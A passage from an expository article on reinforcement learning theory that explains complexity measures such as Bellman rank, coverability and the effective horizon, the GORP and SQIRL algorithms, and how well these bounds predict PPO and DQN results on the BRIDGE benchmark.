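The reward and the probability of each next state are then weighted sums of the features, and so is the Q-function of every policy. Sample complexity grows polynomially with the horizon and the number of features d, and it does not depend on the number of states. A table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair, so d = 84 for the lock. Conserva and colleagues write that no known features satisfy such strong assumptions for real benchmarks.

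*Bellman rank* covers more cases. The *Bellman error* of a candidate Q-function is the gap between the value it gives an action and the expected sum of the reward and the value it gives the best next action. Bellman rank is the rank of a matrix with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate, in which each entry is the candidate's average Bellman error on the states that the policy reaches. If the rank is low, a few well-chosen policies are enough to identify every bad candidate. The matching algorithm follows the candidate with the highest predicted return and, if the prediction is wrong, discards all candidates with large errors on the states it just visited. Jamieson, in a 2026 course, presents Bellman rank as a common explanation for why learning is efficient in both tables and linear MDPs. For a neural network, however, the matrix has a column for every possible setting of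 the weights, so nobody can write it down for an Atari game. The rank is at most the number of states, but a guarantee based on that limit again depends on the number of states.

The *eluder dimension* of a function approximator is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the value at each input can't be predicted from the values at earlier ones. For a table it equals the number of entries, and for weighted sums of d features it is roughly d. For neural networks it is much larger. Even a shallow network with ReLU units, which output zero on one side of a boundary and rise on the other, can be flat everywhere except in one small region. Values in that region can't be predicted from values elsewhere, and the number of separate regions grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Conserva and colleagues conclude that all the usual benchmarks would be infinitely hard by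 this measure.

The most general measure is the *decision-estimation coefficient*, from *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021). It is the value of a game. The learner has an estimate M̂ of the environment and chooses a probability distribution p over policies. An opponent then chooses the true environment M:

$$\min_p \max_M \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p}\left[\, \text{regret}_M(\pi) - \lambda D^2\big(M(\pi), \hat M(\pi)\big) \right].$$

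Regret here covers a single episode of following π. D measures how clearly the results of following π would show that M̂ is wrong, and λ sets the weight of that information. The coefficient is large if the learner can lose a lot of return while getting little evidence that M̂ is wrong, as in the tree. It yields both upper and lower bounds for a very wide range of problems. It may well be finite for common benchmarks, but Conserva and colleagues describe it as intractable to compute.

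A newer measure, *coverability*, distinguishes the lock from the tree. It measures how well a single distribution over states can cover everything that any policy might reach (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2023, *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*). At each step in the lock after the first, the agent is either at the right position or in the dead end. A distribution that gives each a probability of 1/2 always gives it at least half the probability that any policy does, so coverability is 2. At the last step of the tree, there are 4¹⁹ equally reachable states, so coverability is about 275 billion. Xie and colleagues also prove that Bellman rank does not fully capture coverability. But calculating coverability exactly requires knowing which states every policy can reach, and for a large game this is no easier to find out than the number of states.

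### Exactly linear values are not enough

A neural network's last layer computes a weighted sum of features. If training had already produced d features whose weighted sum could exactly equal the optimal Q-function, only the d weights would remain to be learned, which would be easy in supervised learning.

Reinforcement learning can require exponentially many samples. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) proved this for features that fit the optimal values approximately, in problems that would be tractable if the data distribution were fixed. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) extended the result to features that fit perfectly. Even with a simulator, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features or with the horizon, whichever gives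 the smaller number.

The hard environments in that second proof rely on tiny differences in value between the best action and the rest. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, therefore required the best action's value to exceed the others' by a fixed margin in every state. This requirement makes the problem tractable with a simulator, but an agent that has to play each episode from the start still needs exponentially many samples.

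Their construction has m ordinary states, a terminal state and one action named after each ordinary state. One of these actions is secretly the best:

- The secret action pays between 1/6 and 1/2 and ends play.
- The action named after the agent's present state pays 1/8 and ends play.
- Any other action has a small cost. It moves the agent to the state it is named after with a probability of at most 1/2, and otherwise ends play.

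An agent that doesn't know the secret action can always get 1/8, which is at least 1/24 below the optimum. To do better, it must find the secret action, but the other actions have the same features, costs and movements whichever action is secret. Only the rewards at the last step reveal which one it is. In an episode of 20 steps, the agent reaches that step with a probability of at most 1 in 524,288 (2¹⁹). Otherwise it has to guess the secret action, and the number of actions grows exponentially with d.

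The optimal Q-function is nonetheless exactly linear. Wang and colleagues assign each action a vector of d numbers, with all the vectors nearly at right angles to one another, and the weights to be learned are essentially the secret action's vector. About d measurements of the optimal Q-function would determine the weights, but the agent never observes that function. It observes a reward and a next state, and the value of that state depends on what an optimal agent would do from there. A learner with a simulator avoids this problem by going directly to the last step, where the reward equals the optimal value, and fitting the weights there.

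This construction has e^(d/288) actions for d features, which gives 32 actions for 1,000 features and about 10¹⁵ for 10,000. The common benchmarks in Laidlaw and colleagues' study have between 3 and 18. The theorem therefore shows that linear optimal values are not enough to explain success, but it does not show that any particular game is hard.

Efficient learning is easier to guarantee when the environment's rules are deterministic. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for environments with deterministic rules and random starting states, provided that the Q-function of every policy is linear in known features. Standard robot simulations have such rules and starting states, as do Atari games when the emulator doesn't randomly repeat actions, but they may not have suitable features. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*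 (2025) shows that computing a good policy is generally intractable if only some policies have linear Q-functions.

### The completeness assumption

Most positive results for learning Q-functions assume more than that the right answer is among the candidates, a condition called *realizability*. They also assume *Bellman completeness*. Take any candidate f and compute its *backup*, the function

$$(\mathcal{T} f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} f(s',a')\right].$$

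DQN's training target is a discounted, one-sample version of this backup. Completeness requires the backup of every candidate value function to be a candidate as well. If it isn't, the algorithm must replace the backup with the nearest function it can represent, and the resulting errors accumulate over the horizon.

The three-cell corridor shows how demanding completeness is. If we ignore the time limit and start with only the optimal Q-function, the class is complete because that function is its own backup. Suppose we then add a candidate that gives every action a value of 1/2. Its backup correctly gives 1 for stepping into the goal and 0 for stepping out of the exit, but still gives 1/2 for everything else. This backup is a third function, outside the class. Adding it isn't enough, because its own backup is a fourth function, and the class becomes complete again only after three such additions.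 Realizability holds throughout, because the class always contains the optimal Q-function.

The theorist Gene Li argues in *An Incomplete Theory for RL* that the completeness assumption puts theory "at odds with RL practice". He thinks realizability seems reasonable because a huge network can probably approximate the optimal Q-function, but completeness may not hold, even approximately, outside simple linear settings. Because adding one function can destroy completeness, the theory does not guarantee that a larger network will work as well as a smaller one. Practitioners, however, routinely use networks far larger than they need and don't expect this to break the algorithm. Steier adds that one can rarely check completeness in advance.

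Theorists adopted the completeness assumption to solve a problem with random transitions. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. The true Q-function values the action at 1/2, which differs from each observed outcome by 1/2, so its average squared error is 1/4. A false candidate that values the action and both next states at 1/2 has an observed error of 0. An algorithm that minimised this error would choose the false candidate. Two independent outcomes from the same state would reveal the mistake, but an agent in a large environment seldom returns to the same state. Completeness allows the algorithm to estimate how much of the error is due to chance and subtract it. Li notes that letting the agent restart from states it has already visited would also work. The problem doesn't arise in deterministic environments.

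Researchers have only partly settled whether efficient learning is possible without completeness. Li asks whether low coverability and realizability are enough for an agent that learns Q-functions by ordinary interaction, and reports that others have conjectured they aren't. When an agent learns from a fixed dataset, even completeness isn't always enough. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) constructs a class that is realizable and complete but can't be learned efficiently if the data cover only part of the environment.

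Li also posed the question for algorithms that search a class of policies directly. Here completeness means that improving any policy in the class by one step gives another policy in the class. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (Li, 2026) settled the question with results obtained through GPT 5.6 Pro. The learner can need a number of episodes exponential in the horizon, even when it knows that the class contains an optimal policy and can start episodes from a spread of intermediate states that covers every state any policy can reach.

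The proof uses combination locks in which each position shows a new picture on every visit, so the agent can't recognise the position and R-MAX's records would be useless. Li adds a second lock so that starting in the middle doesn't let the agent learn the last actions first and work backwards. From any intermediate start, rewards of 0 and 1/2 are equally common unless the agent's whole remaining sequence is correct, so a guess with one mistake looks the same as one that is wrong throughout.

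A stronger condition, that the starting states cover the possible results of every action, reduces the exponent from the horizon T to its square root. Li achieves this by learning blocks of √T steps at a time, so errors multiply only at the boundaries between blocks. The new upper bound may still be too large to be useful in practice. With two actions, 100 steps and a coverage factor of 8, its main term is 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴ episodes.

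### What the theorems are for

Many theorists would say they never aimed to forecast training runs. *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a Windows on Theory post based on a guest lecture by Sham Kakade, examines which conditions are *necessary* for provably efficient learning. Wang and colleagues likewise note that researchers had found many sufficient conditions but knew far less about which were necessary. A single contrived environment can answer that question by showing that a proposed condition is too weak to guarantee efficient learning. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* describes its setting as "highly idealized" and justifies the work by the algorithms and proof techniques that such problems have produced.

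Supervised learning has a similar history. Li recalls that its classical worst-case theory was complete and elegant but often pessimistic, and that researchers then developed measures that depend on the actual data.

The reply defends the theorems well, but it also limits what anyone can infer from them. A proof that random exploration needs exponentially many steps in the hardest environment is compatible with PPO solving 95 of Laidlaw and colleagues' 155 environments and failing in the other 60. The proof does rule out the idea that either a network's ability to represent the optimal values or a clear margin between the best action and the rest fully explains the successes. The environments that PPO solves must have some further property that the lock lacks, and the effective horizon is an attempt to identify it.

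## Why does exploring at random often work?

In the three-cell corridor, the action with the highest value under random play was always the optimal one. To check whether the same is true of real benchmarks, Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the random policy's Q-function exactly for each of their 155 environments. In about two-thirds of them, an agent that always takes an action with the highest value under random play behaves optimally.

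This is possible even though the random policy usually plays very badly. An agent only needs to know which action is best, and values that are far too low can still be in the right order, as they are in the corridor.

### A tree in which random play helps or misleads

In a tree with three steps and two actions, left and right, going right three times gives a reward of 1 at the end. Going left at the first step gives a smaller reward immediately and nothing afterwards. No other sequence gives any reward, so the best first action is to go right.

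Under random play, going right first is worth 1/4, because only one of the four possible continuations pays. If left pays 1/8, the values under random play therefore favour the correct action. If left pays 3/4, they favour the wrong one, and an agent that trusts them will collect 3/4 and miss the reward of 1. (This second case comes from a proof by Laidlaw and colleagues.)

Searching further ahead corrects the mistake. Suppose the agent tries every pair of actions for the first two steps and plays randomly only at the third. The best pair beginning with right is then worth 1/2. If it tries all sequences of three actions, the best sequence is worth 1.

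| Steps searched | Value of right | Choice if left pays 1/8 | Choice if left pays 0.4 | Choice if left pays 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | Right | Left | Left |
| 2 | 1/2 | Right | Right | Left |
| 3 | 1 | Right | Right | Right |

Random play makes the worse action look better here because that action's reward comes early and random actions rarely reach the better reward. In a longer tree of the same kind, an early reward of 3/4 causes the agent to choose the wrong action until it searches all the way to the end.

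In some environments, the action with the highest value under random play is always optimal. This is true when the rules are deterministic and the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal before time runs out, as in all the MiniGrid mazes that Laidlaw and colleagues used. If the agent can still reach the goal after an action, random play has at least a small chance of getting there, so the action has a positive value; otherwise its value is zero. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves a similar result for reasoning tasks in which a language model's final answer is either correct or not.

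The combination lock is also an environment of this kind. At its first position, the right action has a value of 1/4¹⁹ under random play, and the other three have a value of 0. The agent would therefore have to try the right action about 275 billion times, on average, to see one reward. An agent that relies on random play can fail because a wrong action has the highest value under random play, or because the right action's value is higher by too little for the agent to detect. The effective horizon accounts for both problems.

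### The GORP algorithm

Laidlaw and colleagues define the effective horizon through a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It has two settings: k is the number of steps to search exhaustively, and m is the number of times to try each sequence of k actions. GORP chooses the actions of an episode one at a time:

1. Start with the first step, i = 1.
2. List every possible sequence of k actions from step i onwards. With A actions to choose from, there are Aᵏ sequences.
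3. Play m episodes for each sequence. Each episode begins with the actions already chosen for steps 1 to i − 1, continues with the k listed actions and ends with random play.
4. For each sequence, average the reward collected from step i onwards over its m episodes.
5. Take the sequence with the highest average and fix its first action as the choice for step i. Discard the rest of the sequence.
6. Move to the next step and repeat until all T actions are fixed.

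In the three-cell corridor with k = 1 and m = 10, GORP first plays ten episodes that start by going right and ten that start by going left. Each episode that starts by going right has a 1/4 chance of reaching the goal, so the chance that all ten fail is about 6% (0.75¹⁰). Otherwise GORP fixes "right" as the first action. At the second step the chance that all ten fail is 0.1%, and at the third step going right always succeeds. GORP finds the optimal policy at least 94% of the time, using at most 180 steps of interaction. Trying all eight sequences would take only 24 steps, but GORP has the advantage in longer episodes, where the number of complete sequences becomes enormous.

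GORP explores at random, like PPO and DQN, but is much easier to analyse. It averages independent samples from a fixed policy, so we can use textbook statistics to predict how accurate each average will be. PPO and DQN change the agent's behaviour as they learn, which changes the data for the next update.

### Defining the effective horizon

Write Q¹ for the random policy's Q-function. One step of *Q-value iteration* (QVI) replaces the random action that comes next with the best one:

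$$Q^{i+1}_t(s,a) = R(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q^i_{t+1}(s', a').$$

Here R is the reward and s′ is the state that follows s after action a. An environment is *k-QVI-solvable* if every policy that always takes an action with the highest Qᵏ value is optimal. The tree above is 1-QVI-solvable if the reward for going left is 1/8, 2-QVI-solvable if it is 0.4 and 3-QVI-solvable if it is 3/4. Every deterministic environment is T-QVI-solvable, because searching all T steps leaves no steps to be played at random.

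The idea of looking several steps ahead before relying on a value function is older than GORP. *Beyond the One Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines an *h-greedy* policy, which takes the first action of the best h-step plan. Its algorithm alternates between finding such a policy and estimating the policy's value. GORP improves the policy only once, starting from random play.

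The cost of GORP follows from counting. At each of T steps it tries Aᵏ sequences, with m episodes for each sequence and T steps in each episode. The total is

$$T \times A^k \times m \times T = T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}.$$

The last expression uses the fact that m equals A raised to the power log_A m. Now let m_k be the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy with a given k, or infinity if no m is enough. The effective horizon is

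$$H = \min_k \left( k + \log_A m_k \right),$$

and with the best settings GORP's sample complexity is exactly T²Aᴴ.

For example, suppose an environment has A = 3 actions and T = 50 steps, and GORP succeeds with k = 1 and m = 100. It then needs 50² × 3 × 100 = 750,000 steps of interaction. If these are the best settings, the effective horizon is 1 + log₃ 100, or about 5.2. Searching one more step would triple the interaction needed, so it would be worthwhile only if GORP then needed fewer than 34 episodes per sequence.

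The effective horizon H cannot exceed the real horizon T, because GORP can always set k = T and m = 1 and try every action sequence once. Its sample complexity is then about 2T times the worst-case bound of T⌈Aᵀ/2⌉. GORP needs far fewer samples than that bound when H is much smaller than T, because the exponent is H rather than T.

### Bounding H from the gap between actions

The definition of H doesn't provide a way to calculate it. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore prove an upper bound on H that depends on the *gap* Δ, the difference in Qᵏ value between the best and second-best actions in a state. GORP needs more episodes to distinguish the actions when the gap is smaller.

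The proof estimates how often GORP will pick a worse sequence by bad luck. If rewards are never negative, the reward collected from state s onwards lies between 0 and V*, the most that any policy could collect from there. Its average is at most Q, the highest Qᵏ value in that state. These two facts limit its variance to QV*. By Bernstein's inequality, a standard result about averages, a particular worse sequence then matches or beats the best one with a probability of at most

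$$\exp\left(-\frac{m\Delta^2}{6\,QV^*}\right).$$

GORP makes fewer than Aᵏ such comparisons at each of T steps. If each has a failure probability of at most 1/(2TAᵏ), the whole run succeeds at least half the time. Solving for m gives, for any k-QVI-solvable environment with non-negative rewards,

$$H \le k + \log_A\left( 6 \ln(2TA^k) \cdot \max \frac{Q\,V^*}{\Delta^2} \right).$$

The maximum is over all the states that an optimal policy might visit.

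This formula shows how much the arrangement of rewards matters. Take a tree with three actions and 50 steps, in which one action at each step is correct and a single mistake rules out any further progress. Laidlaw and colleagues compare three ways of rewarding the agent:

- With *sparse* rewards, the agent gets 1 for completing all 50 correct actions and nothing otherwise. At the first step, both Q and Δ are 1/3⁴⁹ and V* is 1, so QV*/Δ² is 3⁴⁹. The formula gives a limit of about 53, which is no help, since H can't exceed 50.
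- With *dense* rewards, the agent gets 1 immediately for each correct action. A correct first action followed by random play is worth 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.5, while a wrong one is worth 0. V* is 50, so QV*/Δ² is about 33 and H is at most 7.4.
- With *delayed* rewards, the agent earns the same total as with dense rewards but receives it all at the end. When GORP compares two actions at a given step, the rewards already earned add the same amount to both averages. GORP therefore makes the same choices as with dense rewards, and H is unchanged.

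The table compares the resulting bound on GORP's sample complexity with the bound from the effective planning window, which ignores all rewards beyond the window.

| Rewards | Limit on H | Effective-horizon bound (steps) | Planning-window bound (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 50 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Dense | 7.4 | 8.6 million | 7,500 |
| Delayed | 7.4 | 8.6 million | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |

The planning-window bound is much better with dense rewards, where the agent can choose correctly by looking only at the next reward, but it is useless when the same rewards arrive late. GORP handles the delay because it plays randomly to the end of the episode, so it picks up late rewards without an exhaustive search. The strategic-exploration bound is useless in all three cases because it grows with the number of states, and this tree has more than 10²³ states.

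### Freeway and an empty room

The first 50 steps of Freeway, the road-crossing game, make a more realistic test. The agent has three actions and chooses one every half-second, so the episode covers 25 seconds of play. The environment is 1-QVI-solvable, and the gap formula gives H ≤ 10.2. The bound on GORP's sample complexity is therefore

$$50^2 \times 3^{10.2} \approx 184 \text{ million steps.}$$

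The bound is more than 100 times too high, since PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps. But it is still far lower than the worst-case bound for an environment of this size, which is about 10²⁵ steps.

Much of the remaining error comes from the formula. It depends on the worst state that an optimal policy might visit, even if GORP almost never reaches that state, and it relies on inequalities such as Bernstein's, which are imprecise for small samples. Laidlaw and colleagues also describe a more exact calculation. For a given m, it works backwards from the last step to bound the chance that GORP makes a mistake in each state. It then searches for the smallest m that keeps the overall chance of failure below one half. For Freeway, this reduces the limit on H to 8.1 and the bound to about 18 million steps.

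The improvement is greater still in Empty-5x5, a MiniGrid room where the agent can turn left, turn right or go forward and must reach a green square within 100 steps. For environments with a single goal reward, a separate theorem gives

$$H \le 1 + \log_A \frac{\ln(2T)}{p},$$

where p is the lowest chance that random play reaches the goal after any action that leaves it reachable. In this room p is about 1/729, so H is at most 8.5, which corresponds to 116 million steps. The more exact calculation gives less than 1.64, or about 60,000 steps. Two random episodes per action are then enough, because an agent wandering around a small room for 100 steps will usually find the square.

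The effective horizon, H, also depends on the time limit. Extending Freeway from 50 steps to 70 raises the calculated bound on H only from 8.1 to 9.1. But at 100 steps, the environment is no longer k-QVI-solvable for any k below 39, and the bound rises to 55. If the highest-valued action is wrong at even one step, the agent needs a larger k, and GORP uses that k at every step.

### Adding chance

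GORP learns a fixed list of actions, which is unreliable if the same actions can lead to different states. It also estimates an action's value by returning to the same state many times, which an agent often can't do when the environment is random.

Chance can also make random play more misleading. Suppose one action wins 60% of the time whatever the agent does next, and another leads to a state where one of four actions is certain to win and the other three lose. Under random play, the first action is worth 0.6 and the second 0.25, although the second is worth 1 to an agent that plays well. The agent needs to search two steps to find that the second is better. In a deterministic environment with a single goal reward, a worse action could not have a higher value under random play than a better one.

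In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) nonetheless found that one step is often enough. They added randomness to the 155 environments with *sticky actions*, which repeat the previous action 25% of the time. In more than half of the resulting environments, always choosing the action with the highest value under random play still achieves at least 95% of the best possible return.

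Their algorithm, *shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning* (SQIRL), replaces GORP's averages with *regression*, meaning that it fits a function, such as a neural network, to examples from many states. For each step i from 1 to T, SQIRL does the following:

1. It plays m episodes, using the policy already learned for the steps before i and random actions from then on.
2. It fits a function that takes the state and action at step i + k − 1 and predicts the total reward from there to the end. This estimates Q¹.
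3. If k is more than 1, it works backwards to step i. At each step it fits a function that predicts the immediate reward plus the highest estimated value in the next state. These k − 1 rounds estimate Q², Q³ and so on up to Qᵏ.
4. It fixes the policy for step i: in any state, take the action with the highest estimated Qᵏ value.

SQIRL outputs a rule that covers every state instead of a list of actions, so the agent can respond to what happens. With k = 1, it only predicts observed total rewards, which is ordinary supervised learning, and never uses its own estimates as training targets.

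### What the regression has to achieve

The guarantee for SQIRL rests on two assumptions about the regression. First, its average squared error must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/m when it learns from m independent samples of random play. Second, when the targets contain estimates of the next state's value, errors in those estimates may grow by at most a fixed factor α in each backward round, apart from a further error that shrinks as m grows. Both assumptions concern only situations like those in the training data, where neural networks often predict well. Their predictions are much less reliable in unfamiliar situations.

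Laidlaw and colleagues prove that least-squares regression meets these assumptions for many classes of function, including neural networks of a fixed size, as long as the class contains the functions Q¹ to Qᵏ. The class doesn't need to be Bellman complete, but without completeness, errors can slightly more than double in each backward round, and the bound on sample complexity grows by a factor of 5. Five steps of lookahead involve four such rounds, which multiply the bound by 625. Working back through a 50-step episode would take 49 rounds and multiply it by about 10³⁴. A short lookahead therefore limits the growth of errors as well as the size of the search.

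The proof assumes that the regression finds the network with the smallest squared error on the training data. Gradient descent, the usual training method, is not guaranteed to find that network, so whether the assumption holds in practice has to be tested by experiment.

### The stochastic effective horizon

Since GORP can't solve most random environments, Laidlaw and colleagues define the *stochastic effective horizon* without it. They scale rewards so that the total in an episode lies between 0 and 1, and let Δ_k be the smallest gap in Qᵏ values between the best action and the next best, over all states and steps. If the environment is k-QVI-solvable, then

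$$\bar H_k = k + \log_A \frac{1}{\Delta_k^2},$$

and otherwise it is infinite. The stochastic effective horizon is the smallest of these values over all k. With four actions, k = 1 and a gap of 1/8, 1/Δ² is 64, which is 4³, so the result is 1 + 3 = 4. Halving the gap to 1/16 would raise it to 5. In deterministic environments, H is never larger than this measure by more than a logarithmic term.

The main theorem states that SQIRL finds a policy within ε of the best possible return, with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of steps of order

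$$\frac{k\,T^3\,\alpha^{2(k-1)}\,A^{\bar H_k}\,D}{\varepsilon}.$$

This leaves out constants and logarithms. D measures the complexity of the function class and includes the dependence on δ. For a table, D is roughly the number of state-action pairs. For a neural network, it grows slightly faster than the number of parameters times the number of layers.

The proof has three steps:

1. The random data contain each action only 1/A of the time. Taking the highest of A estimates can therefore multiply the average squared error by A, and this happens in every backward round. That is why the cost is exponential in k.
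2. SQIRL can choose a wrong action only where some estimate is off by at least half the gap. A small average squared error means that this happens rarely.
3. If the chance of a wrong action is at most ε/T at each of T steps, the chance of any mistake in the episode is at most ε. Since the return is never more than 1, the expected loss is also at most ε.

The theorem explains why the time needed for random exploration need not grow exponentially with the length of the episode. It is much less useful for estimating how long training will take. In the example with a stochastic effective horizon of 4, if episodes last 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 20³ × 4⁴ / 0.1, or about 20 million, before multiplying by D. For a network with a million parameters, D would raise this to tens of trillions or more.

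### From GORP and SQIRL to PPO and DQN

None of these theorems covers PPO or DQN. The closest results from Laidlaw and colleagues are for two variants of GORP in deterministic environments. PG-GORP estimates the value of each action with the same formula as basic policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs. FQI-GORP fits Q-values by minimising squared errors, as DQN does. With random exploration, their sample complexities are at most about two and four times, respectively, the limit that the gap formula gives for GORP, although the proof for PG-GORP requires the environment to be 1-QVI-solvable. Both variants fix the policy one step at a time, whereas PPO and DQN update it for all steps at once and then explore with the improved policy.

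These variants, like GORP, can also explore with a policy that isn't random, such as one trained on human play. The definitions stay the same, except that Q¹ is now that policy's Q-function. A better starting policy may reach rewards that random play would miss, but it must still take every action often enough. If it takes one of three actions only 1% of the time, the bound for PG-GORP rises by a factor of 33.

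There are reasons to expect PPO and DQN to benefit from the same property of an environment. PPO usually starts with a nearly random policy, so its first updates favour the actions that do best when random play follows. In the corridor whose exit gives a reward of 0.1, always going left is a local optimum. Under random play, however, going right from cell 1 has a value of 0.275 and going left only 0.1, so an agent that starts at random is pushed away from that optimum. DQN also begins by acting randomly. This is only an argument by analogy, because DQN's targets assume the best next action instead of a random one, and both algorithms soon stop exploring purely at random.

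A large effective horizon is a sign of difficulty mainly for algorithms that explore at random. The combination lock's effective horizon is close to 20, the full length of the episode, but R-MAX opens it within 1,680 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues prove, however, that for any H up to T, there are environments with an effective horizon of at most H in which every algorithm needs a number of steps exponential in H.

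The effective horizon can overestimate how much interaction deep RL needs, because GORP learns each step separately. In the first 30 steps of Pong, the agent has to return the ball several times, and GORP has to learn each return from scratch. GORP needs more than 80 million steps of interaction, while PPO and DQN need fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the networks learn to hit the ball once and then reuse the skill.

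SQIRL also uses a neural network, but this doesn't fully close the gap between it and algorithms like PPO and DQN. In the 50-step version of Freeway with sticky actions, PPO found an optimal policy in 480,000 steps and DQN in 740,000, while SQIRL failed to find one within 5 million, even after Laidlaw and colleagues tuned k and m for that environment. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding deep RL, not as a practical replacement. Only experiments can show whether the effective horizon predicts the results of PPO and DQN.

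## How well do measures of an environment's difficulty predict success and failure?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effective horizon against real training runs in BRIDGE, their collection of 155 deterministic environments. It contains 67 versions of Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 MiniGrid mazes.

### Building BRIDGE

For each environment, a program started from the opening state, tried every action, stored the reward and the next state, and repeated this for each new state until it found no more. One saved state of the Atari emulator takes 10 to 12 kilobytes and 100 million would fill more than a terabyte, so the program had to compress them heavily. It then merged states that had the same screen, the same rewards and the same next states.

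To keep the number of states below 100 million, Laidlaw and colleagues limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps. In most Atari games, they also made each action last 30 frames instead of the usual four. Some games had too many states even with 10 steps, so the researchers left those games out of BRIDGE. Montezuma's Revenge offered no reward within 10 steps and had too many states at 20, so they used 15. Other games appear several times with different step limits.

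### A yes-or-no test

The simplest predictor is whether an agent plays optimally by always taking the action with the highest value under random play. This table shows how many environments PPO solved within five million steps, with and without that property:

| Is it optimal to follow the random policy's values? | PPO solved | PPO failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 | 77% |
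| No | 15 | 36 | 29% |

Predicting that PPO will succeed exactly where the property holds would be right for 116 of the 155 environments, or 75%, compared with 61% for always predicting success. The property therefore helps predict whether PPO will succeed, but PPO can succeed without it and fail with it. One reason PPO can fail with it is that the right action's advantage may be too small to detect, as in the combination lock.

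PPO solved 15 environments that lacked the property, and in these, searching a few steps ahead before relying on random play was enough to find an optimal policy.

### Five bounds compared

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the effective-horizon bound with the three bounds discussed earlier and with one based on *covering length*, the number of episodes random play needs for an even chance of trying every action in every state at least once.

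They also added two measures of how well each bound separates the environments an algorithm solves from those it doesn't. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the bound is lower for a randomly chosen solved environment than for a randomly chosen unsolved one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Accuracy* is the share of environments classified correctly when success is predicted below the best possible cut-off and failure above it. Each cell gives the figure for PPO, then for DQN.

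| Bound | Rank correlation | Median factor off | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 / 0.15 | 72 billion / 55 billion | 0.57 / 0.67 | 63% / 76% |
| Covering length | 0.35 / 0.27 | 6.3 million / 3.9 million | 0.78 / 0.86 | 72% / 85% |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 / 0.58 | 110,000 / 80,000 | 0.78 / 0.88 | 75% / 85% |
| Strategic exploration | 0.26 / 0.31 | 20 / 31 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 67% / 77% |
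| Effective horizon | 0.81 / 0.74 | 31 / 67 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 86% / 86% |

The effective horizon ranks environments by difficulty better than any other bound. It correlates with PPO's results slightly more strongly than DQN's measured results do, at 0.77. It also best predicts whether PPO will succeed at all, with about 22 errors in 155 environments, compared with 39 for the yes-or-no test.

The effective horizon's advantage is much smaller for DQN. DQN solved 75% of the environments, so always predicting success would be 75% accurate. The covering-length and planning-window bounds are 85% accurate, predicting the outcome correctly in only one or two fewer environments than the effective horizon.

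For PPO, the strategic-exploration bound differs from the measured number of steps by a median factor of 20, compared with 31 for the effective horizon. But it is easy to do fairly well on this test, because it counts only solved environments, all of which took fewer than five million steps. A constant guess of 500,000 would be within a factor of 10 for every environment that took more than 50,000. The strategic-exploration bound ignores where the rewards are, which helps to explain its poor ranking.

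Running GORP gives a closer estimate of PPO's sample complexity than the effective-horizon bound does. GORP's measured sample complexity was typically within a factor of 7.3 of PPO's. GORP also found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the environments.

### Predicting the effect of a change

A practitioner can often make a difficult environment easier. *Reward shaping* adds small rewards for progress. In the corridor, the agent might gain a little for each step towards the goal and lose the same amount for each step back, so that it can't collect reward by walking back and forth. Carefully designed shaping rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. The practitioner can also start with a policy trained on human play or on a similar environment.

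Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the MiniGrid mazes with shaped rewards and ran PPO with pretrained policies in 82 BRIDGE environments. They compared the predicted and actual changes in sample complexity. Several bounds don't depend on the rewards or the starting policy, so they always predict no change.

| Test | Prediction from | Correlation with actual change | Median factor off |
|---|---|---|---|
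| Shaping, PPO | Effective horizon | 0.48 | 2.4 |
| | Planning window | 0.20 | 2.1 |
| | No change | 0 | 1.3 |
| Shaping, DQN | Effective horizon | 0.35 | 12 |
| | Planning window | 0.70 | 12 |
| | No change | 0 | 1.9 |
| Pretrained policy, PPO | Effective horizon | 0.57 | 2.7 |
| | Covering length | −0.36 | 25,000 |
| | No change | 0 | 2.2 |

The effective horizon gives some idea of which changes will help PPO most, but Laidlaw and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that it predicts these effects accurately. In the shaping test, the planning window is a much better guide than the effective horizon to which changes will help DQN most. In all three tests, predicting no change at all gives a smaller typical error than the effective horizon does. Shaping altered PPO's sample complexity by a factor of 1.3 or less in half of the cases, so the effective horizon often predicted a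 large effect where there was only a small one.

### Sticky actions

The second study by Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the comparison on versions of the BRIDGE environments with sticky (randomly repeated) actions. PPO solved 96 of the 155 environments and DQN solved 76. SQIRL, their extension of GORP to stochastic environments, solved 69, while GORP solved only 26.

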